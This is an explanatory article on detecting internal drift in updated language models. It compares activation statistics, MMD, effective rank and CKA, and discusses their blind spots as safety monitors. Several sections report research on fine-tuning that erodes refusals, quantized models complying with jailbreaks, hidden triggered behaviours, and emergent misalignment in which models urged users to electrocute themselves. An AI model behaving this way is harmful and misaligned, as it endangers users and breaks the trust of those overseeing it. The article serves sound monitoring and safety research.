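# Monitoring Internal Drift in Updated Neural Networks

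## What changes inside a model when it is updated

Internal drift is a measured difference between the inner workings of an updated neural network and those of an earlier version. A neural network computes its output using a very large set of stored numbers called weights. An update is any change to those weights or to the numerical format that holds them. Developers often update language models by training them on fresh data, adapting them to a customer's task, or compressing them to fit on a phone. Someone who has both versions can measure drift by running the same inputs through each and calculating how much their intermediate values differ. The earlier version is called the reference checkpoint, and it is usually the one whose safety the developer assessed.

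A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rests on tests of one particular set of weights, but those weights change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names, that businesses fine-tune them for work such as medical triage, and that training pipelines increasingly feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. There is interest in examining a model's internals because repeating every safety test after every change is expensive, and the tests may not cover what changed.

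### One sentence on its way through a model

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The patient should take two tablets every" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released Meta model used in many of the experiments below, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers in sequence. One part of each layer, called attention, mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at "every" comes to include information about the tablets and the patient. Another part transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which might be high for "four" or "six" and close to zero for "banana". It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

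An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input. It exists only while the model processes that input, and a different sentence produces a different activation. The weights are the roughly eight billion numbers that the layers use to compute these vectors, and they are the same for every sentence.

An update changes a model's weights, which in turn changes its activations, a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others. A comparison of activations therefore holds only for the inputs used to make it, whereas weights can be compared without any inputs.

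### The common kinds of update

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples, typically prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. It can change every weight in the model, and it searches for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes −Σ log p(reply | prompt; θ + Δθ), which makes the wanted replies as probable as possible. The formula has no term for refusals, honesty or anything else the developer hoped to keep, so those survive only if the new examples happen not to disturb them.

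*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It leaves a layer's original d × k weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding BA can still change every entry of the weight matrix, but only along 16 directions.

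In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. (They counted preference-training methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning too.) The changed weights were scattered across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost full rank, meaning that they altered the matrices in nearly all directions. This is close to the reverse of LoRA, which can change every entry in a matrix but only in a few directions.

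Some weights appear unchanged because of rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% look identical afterwards in the 16-bit copy that the model computes with. A 16-bit weight changes only if the step exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the 16-bit value changes only after about two dozen steps in the same direction. Until then, a high-precision master copy keeps the running total. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Both explanations may be right, but the count of unchanged weights depends on the number format and the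 tolerance as well as on the training.

Quantization changes a model's weights without further training. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) explains that it stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and that at 4 bits it rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. The 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space. Rounding shifts nearly every weight slightly, and no training objective determines the direction of the shift.

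### Two ways an old safety test can fail to cover the new version

The older example shows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

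Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Their training was somewhat aggressive, with five passes over the data and a fairly high learning rate, and the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left harmful compliance at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8%. LoRA therefore delays the damage more than it prevents it, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weakened substantially after LoRA training on only school mathematics problems. Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 100 harmless ones. They infer that the model could still recognise a harmful request, but that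 fine-tuning had broken the link from recognition to refusal.

Quantization can also shift refusals in either direction. Kaya tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. The copy complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 45.0% for the original. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it. A different 4-bit method changed neither model's compliance. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average rise in harmful compliance of 2.6 points across eight models of under two billion parameters. That rise is small, but developers can infer little from an average about the particular copy they are about to ship.

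The other example is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not produce it. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward inaccurate answers.

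A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model can respond harmfully even when the user has not asked for anything harmful. A test suite made up of harmful requests may well miss emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is best treated as something a narrow update can cause but often does not, and it is still unclear how common it is. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to induce it and scored the rise in eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The Qwen score may be low because the LoRA adapters left most of that model's token-mixing machinery unchanged. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers,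 and the controls' scores hardly changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Some of this disagreement is probably due to the tests used. In Domingues and colleagues' data, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions most studies use, but their discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the same scale.

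### A changed model or changed inputs

A deployed system can start to behave differently even if its weights haven't changed. A medical chatbot gets more questions about fever in January than in July, so its average activations and answers will shift. This shift is hard to distinguish from the effects of an update by monitoring live traffic alone. Running a fixed set of reference prompts through the old and new versions under the same settings ensures that any difference comes from the model.

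With the inputs fixed, drift can be measured in a model's behaviour or in its internals. Behavioural drift is a measured difference in what the two versions output or do, such as how often they refuse, which answers they give, or how far apart their next-token probabilities are (usually measured by KL divergence). Measuring it requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Internal drift is a measured difference in activations, in features derived from them, or in weights. Measuring it requires white-box access, which normally only the developer has unless the weights are public. Summary scores can understate behavioural drift. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 75% both before and after quantization but gets different questions right.

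### Three questions about a drift signal

Papers on drift often run together three things that a signal might tell a developer:

- whether the model changed;
- whether its behaviour changed for the worse;
- whether the signal reveals this sooner than the outputs do.

It is easy to find evidence that a model has changed. Kaya's 8-bit copies were meant to be near-perfect, but they reproduced the original's reply word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts, depending on the model. They still showed no significant shift in how often they complied with harmful requests. Since practically every update changes something, a detector that goes off at any change will go off almost every time.

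It is much harder to tell from the same readings whether a model's behaviour has got worse. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models during fine-tuning along seven trait directions, which are directions in activation space that separate, for instance, honest from dishonest behaviour. Two of their Llama runs drifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs could not be distinguished by distance alone, but they could be by the full profile across the seven traits. A matched benign control is therefore important, because without one a large reading may reflect only ordinary fine-tuning.

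Nghiem and colleagues report that their monitor raised its alarm at or before the point where behaviour became dangerous in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. That count includes any ties, where the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the dangerous behaviour. Such an alarm is still useful because it saves the work of generating and grading answers, but it gives no advance warning. Kaplan interprets the same work as showing that the internal signal and the misaligned answers become detectable at about the same stage of training.

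### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a developer makes seven updates, and thorough testing later shows that three were dangerous and four were safe. A monitor had scored the dangerous ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the safe ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the monitor flags every update that scores above 0.5, it misses the dangerous update at 0.4, a false negative, and flags the safe update at 0.6, a false positive. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous updates that the monitor misses, here one in three, and the false positive rate is the share of safe updates that it flags, here one in four. Moving the threshold can change either rate. At 0.35 the monitor catches all three dangerous updates but still flags one safe one, and at 0.65 it flags no safe updates but still misses one dangerous one.

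AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has twelve pairs of one dangerous and one safe update, and the dangerous update scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a high value does not guarantee that the threshold is well chosen.

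Nghiem and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.8%, a false positive rate of 2.0% and an AUROC of 0.989 on 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. These rates correspond to about four misses and five false alarms. The checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 468 independent trials. A checkpoint was labelled dangerous if more than 6% of its graded answers were misaligned, so any harm that this behavioural test did not detect would count as safe in these figures.

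Nearly half of those checkpoints were dangerous, but the share among a developer's routine updates is presumably smaller. If 100 of 10,000 updates were dangerous, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 98 of them but also flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

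## Comparing activation statistics on a fixed set of prompts

A monitor needs a number to compare against a threshold. The simplest options are activation statistics, which summarise how the activations on the reference prompts have changed.

### Taking the measurement

A developer first chooses the reference prompts. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts on technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics, and made sure none mentioned the traits they were tracking. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 passages of ordinary text.

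Both models then process the same tokens, with the same chat formatting and numerical settings. Stopping at the end of the prompt is simplest, because if each model wrote its own reply, the replies would soon differ and the activations would reflect different text as well as different weights.

The next choice is which token positions and layers to read. The last token of the prompt is a common position because its activation can draw on the whole prompt. Nghiem and colleagues read it at a single layer, which they chose separately for each model. Minder and colleagues read the first five tokens at the middle layer, and found that later positions generally held less information about the fine-tuning. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, left out the first token. Models often direct a large share of their attention to this token whatever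 it is (an "attention sink"), which can distort the statistics. The layer also matters because an update that changes only layers 4 to 8 will not change the activations at layer 3 for any prompt.

The result is two tables, one per model, with a row for each prompt and a column for each entry in the activation vector. With 115 prompts and 4,096 entries, each table holds about 471,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte at 16 bits per number.

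### Turning two sets of activations into one number

Let hᵢ be the reference checkpoint's activation for prompt i, hᵢ′ the updated model's activation for the same prompt, μ and μ′ the averages over all n prompts, and ‖x‖ the length of a vector x. The relative mean shift is

‖μ′ − μ‖ / ‖μ‖.

The division makes shifts comparable across models. Typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 across the models Nghiem and colleagues studied, so a raw shift of 5 could be large in one model and negligible in another.

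The average per-prompt shift measures each prompt's movement before averaging:

(1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ′ − hᵢ‖.

This distance can also be divided by ‖μ‖, and it is never smaller than the mean shift on the same scale. Some researchers use cosine distance instead, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an average cosine distance of about 11% after ordinary fine-tuning, measured on entities held out of the training data, and about 5% with a variant that keeps the model close to its own earlier outputs.

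The mean shift can be 0 even when the activation has changed on every prompt. Suppose one entry of the activation is 10 for two harmless requests and 11 for two harmful ones, and an update swaps these values. The entry rises by 1 on the harmless requests and falls by 1 on the harmful ones, so the mean shift is 0 but the average per-prompt shift is 1. A developer who had recorded only the mean would see no change, even though the update had reversed how this entry separates the two kinds of request. Computing the mean shift separately for each kind of request would reveal the reversal. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes this approach, computing a separate distance for each benchmark's prompts.

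Variance measures how widely the activations spread around their mean. For entry j it is

vⱼ = (1/n) Σ (hᵢⱼ − μⱼ)²,

and the ratio vⱼ′/vⱼ shows how the update changed it. In the example the variance stays at 0.25, because the values have only swapped places. If the harmless requests had instead fallen to 9 and the harmful ones had risen to 12, the mean shift would still be 0 and the per-prompt shift still 1, but the variance would have risen ninefold, to 2.25.

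Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets of activations as whole distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. The common Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the updated set) − 2 × (average k between the sets).

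If the two distributions are the same, activations are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is zero. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes the common rule of setting the width σ to the median distance between all pairs of points. In the example, MMD² is zero when the values swap and about 0.57 when they spread out (with σ = 1). MMD therefore detects changes in spread and shape that comparing means would miss, but it ignores which activation belongs to which prompt.

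The usual sample formula for MMD assumes that the two samples are independent. Running the same reference prompts before and after an update breaks this assumption, because each prompt produces a pair of activations that are usually very similar. These pairs raise the average similarity between the two sets and make the distance look too small. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes a simpler estimator for samples of equal size that avoids the problem by leaving out the paired terms.

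Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations really use. The calculation splits the total variance among perpendicular directions, with pᵢ as the share along direction i, and takes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Some papers instead compute the shares from singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The second example then gives about 2.2, so effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable. The sample size also limits the effective rank, since 115 prompts can show at most 114 directions of variation. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, say roughly 10,000 samples are needed.

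The last statistic is the share of inactive units. A unit is one of the intermediate values inside the part of a layer that transforms each vector separately. Many older networks used an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In those networks, a unit counts as dead if it outputs zero for every input in a sample. Language models mostly use smoother functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, therefore divide a unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the result is 0.01 or less. A dormant unit still contributes something, but very little compared with other units in its layer.

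### How the prompts limit a reading

Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series such as sensor readings. The effective rank of its activations fell from about 50 to 27 on time-series inputs. On ordinary text, it fell from about 165 to 25, and the model got much worse at predicting text. A developer who tested only on inputs from the new task would have missed most of the damage.

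An update can sometimes be detected from activations on prompts unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning in 33 models, whose training ranged from false facts about cake baking to risky financial advice. They gave an AI agent the average differences on unrelated text, translated into related words and sample outputs, and let it ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

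This result probably overstates what a developer could expect from a routine update. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The researchers suspect that the strong signal is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the subject shared by all its training examples even when the input is unrelated.

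A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger is harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a copy of an earlier model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The copy learns the harmless changes, so the remaining difference between the two models' activations should be close to zero on ordinary prompts and large where the hidden behaviour is active. This makes the behaviour easier to recognise, but someone still has to supply an input that triggers it.

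The prompt set should therefore include prompts close to the update's purpose and prompts far from it. Research on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model, already uses both kinds. *FisherEdit* (2026) plots how far each edited prompt's activation moves against the average movement for ten neighbouring prompts that the edit should not affect. For a safety assessment, the set would also need requests that the reference checkpoint refused, since a shift on those matters more than an equal shift on requests for recipes.

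### Giving a reading its scale

A relative mean shift of 0.2 is hard to interpret without repeating the measurement to see how much of it could be noise. Running one model twice on the same prompts shows any numerical noise, and using a second set of prompts shows how much the result depends on the sample. The bootstrap is an easier substitute for new prompts. It recalculates the statistic many times on random resamples of the original data. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for a closely related distance, but warns that it is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero, which is the case that matters most to a developer who hopes to show that nothing changed. A permutation test is better in that case. It randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each prompt's pair of activations and checks how often the shuffled data give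 a distance as large as the real one.

Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds end up with different weights, so part of any shift in activation statistics reflects the seed and not the data. Repeating the training run with different seeds helps measure this noise. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds. A later section reports how large the noise can be.

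Another way to get a sense of scale is to measure changes of known size. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) did this by quantizing 16 models. On two of its three measures of change, 4-bit copies differed from the originals about three times as much as 8-bit copies did.

These comparisons don't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, so they need a matched benign control. Nghiem and colleagues built one from a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports by having GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question. They then fine-tuned four models on each version, using the same 1,000 questions and the same settings. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for those trained on the harmless answers. Yet the benign drift, measured along the seven trait directions, was 72% as large as the dangerous drift in Llama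 and 65% as large in Qwen. Any fine-tuning on these questions might therefore have caused most of the drift in those two models. This also helps explain why the size of the mean shift alone missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints in their main test. The control is imperfect because GPT-4o's answers may differ from the dangerous ones in style as well as content.

A developer who doesn't know whether an update is dangerous can train benign controls and see where the update falls among them. *CANARY* (2026), a method for detecting harmful examples in fine-tuning data, similarly compares a candidate's scores on 10 to 30 prompts with those of a model known to have had benign training. A single control gives only a rough idea of the normal range. Even with ten comparable controls, another benign update would score above all of them one time in eleven, so a false positive rate of 2% requires at least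 49 controls.

### Dormant units and the loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things, is the best-studied case where changes in simple activation statistics accompany a lost ability. It differs from forgetting because the network may still perform well on tasks it has already learned. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in sequence, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

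In a second experiment, the researchers looked for internal signs in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels in a new way for each task, and before each task they ran 2,000 images through the network. As learning got worse, the share of dead units rose, to as much as 25% after 800 tasks in one setting, while effective rank fell and the weights grew. A dead ReLU unit receives no training signal, so it could slow learning. Resetting a few of the least-used units during training preserved the ability to learn, which suggests that inactive units are at least part of the cause. But dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, reduced the ability to learn without worsening any of the three signs.

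Later work found the same signs in more kinds of network. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead or duplicate units increased as training accuracy fell in four architectures, including a vision transformer. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) shows that a change in the inputs can make the count of dead units misleading. In one test the count fell over time, partly because the evaluation set grew from 5 image classes to 100, which gave each unit more chances to respond. The researchers therefore compared the count with that of a network they had reset.

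The evidence from language models is weaker. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each could learn Vietnamese. All eventually learned it more slowly, and the smaller models slowed sooner. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the 106-million-parameter model nearly 80% did. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth rotation while learning kept getting worse. They extrapolate that a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples typically uses a few million tokens at most, so one such update is unlikely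 to cause this loss.

A fall in effective rank isn't necessarily a sign of damage. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model through post-training and found that effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that its solutions had become less varied. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the weight matrix that converts a model's final vectors into token scores. Across 108 small models, this rank helped predict performance but did not determine it.

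A reliable internal sign of lost plasticity would save a lot of computation. For each direct test, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, but they needed only 256 passages of text to count dormant units.

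## Centered kernel alignment and other similarity indices

A mean shift or a per-prompt shift subtracts one model's activations from another's, entry by entry. That makes sense only if each entry plays the same role in both models. Two networks that start training from different random weights have no such correspondence, because nothing fixes which unit learns what. Similarity indices avoid the problem by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs relative to one another. Researchers developed these indices mainly for independently trained networks, but also use them to study how one network changes as training continues.

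### From pairwise similarities to one score

The most common index is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Suppose the prompts include two requests for soup recipes and one for a phishing email. If both models give the recipe requests similar activations and the phishing request a very different one, they arrange these prompts alike, even if the individual activation values differ between the models.

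Let X hold the reference checkpoint's activations, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold the updated model's. Centering subtracts each column's average, so that a row shows how one prompt's activation differs from the typical one. The dot product of two centered rows is positive if the two prompts move the activation away from the average in similar directions, and negative if they move it in opposite directions. The matrix XXᵀ holds these dot products for all pairs of prompts, and YYᵀ holds the same thing for the updated model. CKA treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

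CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Comparing columns instead of rows gives the same number:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

With 10,000 prompts and 4,096 entries per activation, the second form needs matrices of about 17 million numbers instead of 100 million. The score is 1 if the two sets of pairwise similarities are proportional, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

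Linear CKA uses the dot product, while another version uses the Gaussian kernel from MMD. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

### What each index ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights are unrestricted, rotating, stretching or mixing the columns doesn't change the score, and a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with huge variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces the influence of low-variance directions by first discarding the smallest ones, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted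 CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

CCA's flexibility makes it useless when there are few prompts. Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index with this flexibility can't distinguish sets of activations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With the 115 prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used and 4,096 entries per activation, CCA would give perfect correlations between almost any two models.

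Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains:

min ‖XQ − Y‖, where Q can be any rotation or reflection.

For each prompt, nearest-neighbour overlap lists the k prompts with the closest activations in each model and measures how much the two lists share. It depends only on which prompts are closest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all the distances without changing their order can change CKA but not the lists of neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines a hybrid called CKNNA alongside CKA. CKNNA applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models.

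*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these and many other indices and lists the transformations that leave each score unchanged. The table covers the indices discussed here.

| Index | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling all entries equally | Adding one vector to every activation | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
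| Mean CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | responds, unless normalised first | responds, unless centered first | responds |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | ignores | ignores | depends on the measure of closeness | responds |

The fourth column matters for updates because CKA stays at exactly 1 if fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activation for every prompt, however long that vector is. Centering removes this kind of shift, yet Minder and colleagues' agent used average activation differences on unrelated text to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning.

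### How a feature can disappear while CKA stays near 1

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote CKA in terms of the directions along which activations vary. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i in the first model, λⱼ′ the variance along direction j in the second, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between the two across prompts, then

CKA = Σ λᵢ λⱼ′ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σλⱼ′²).

Suppose an activation contains two uncorrelated features. The first has a variance of 100 and might encode the topic, while the second has a variance of 1 and might encode whether the request is harmful. An update preserves the first feature but replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance. The first feature contributes 100 × 100 × 1 to the numerator of CKA and the second contributes 1 × 1 × 0, so the numerator is 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is about 0.9999. The two canonical correlations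 are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5.

Procrustes distance falls between these two. When both sets of activations are centered and scaled to the same total size, its square can range from 0 to 2. Here it is 2/101, or about 1% of the maximum, while CKA is only 0.01% below its maximum. They differ because Procrustes distance weights a lost feature by roughly its share of the variance, while CKA weights it by roughly the square of that share. Neither accounts for how much the later layers rely on the feature. If those layers use it to decide whether to refuse a request, the update has destroyed something important even though CKA has hardly changed.

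A threshold that seems strict can therefore be lenient. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how system prompts change a model's computation, counts a layer as affected if its average CKA falls below 0.95. With two features like those in the example, an update could replace almost 19% of the variance with noise before CKA fell that low.

Small changes spread over many directions also have little effect on CKA. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative difference between the two centered matrices of pairwise similarities. A difference of 1% therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.0002. In one of the paper's measurements, the matrices for Llama-2-7B and a descendant made by merging models differed by 5.6%, but CKA was 0.9992.

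That measurement used fingerprints of the models' attention patterns instead of their layer activations, so it doesn't establish a normal range for ordinary fine-tuning. The method is meant to detect whether one model descends from another, and CKA helps because it stays close to 1 between related models and is low between unrelated model families. A developer checking an update already knows the two models are related, so a CKA of 0.999 is weak evidence that the old safety tests still apply.

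### Why rotations matter when both models share a checkpoint

For independently trained networks, there are good reasons to ignore rotations. Reordering the units in a layer, which is a special case of a rotation or reflection, doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Kornblith and colleagues add that, at least in simple linear networks, rotating the inputs doesn't affect how training proceeds. An index sensitive to rotations would show large differences between two networks that had learned the same thing.

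An updated model starts with the same weights as its reference checkpoint, so each entry of the activation vector begins with the same role in both. The later layers depend on particular directions in the activations. If an update rotates the activations at one layer and leaves the later layers alone, the output will usually change. The later layers could instead change to cancel the rotation, but a probe trained on the old activations might still fail. CKA between the old and new activations at that layer is 1 in either case. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) makes the same point about joining two networks. Rotating the activations at the join leaves CKA unchanged, but most rotations would make them unusable for the second network.

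In the earlier, extreme example, an update swapped one entry's values between two harmless and two harmful requests. After centering, the entry goes from (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Every pairwise product stays the same, so CKA is 1. A reflection maps the old values exactly onto the new ones, so the Procrustes distance is 0. But any later layer that relied on this entry would now treat harmful requests as harmless.

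A developer can avoid this blind spot by computing the direct distance ‖X − Y‖ as well as the Procrustes distance. The direct distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance, and the difference shows how much of the change a rotation or reflection could explain. In the swap, the squared direct distance is 4 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0, so a reflection explains all of it. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, both squared distances average 2 per prompt, so rotation explains none of it. Neither result shows whether the change is harmful, but they point to different follow-up tests.

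### Tests against what networks do

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity indices could match corresponding layers between networks. They trained ten 10-layer image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another network and checked whether it was in the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the versions of CCA. This result helped make CKA popular, but its advantage was much smaller in transformers, where all the indices did reasonably well. The test didn't examine whether a lower CKA goes with different behaviour.

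Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good similarity index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They worked mainly with BERT, an early language model, and used the distance between models trained with different random seeds as a baseline. They then deleted directions from the last layer's activations, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Before any deletions, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

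| Index | Share of directions deleted before the distance exceeded the baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

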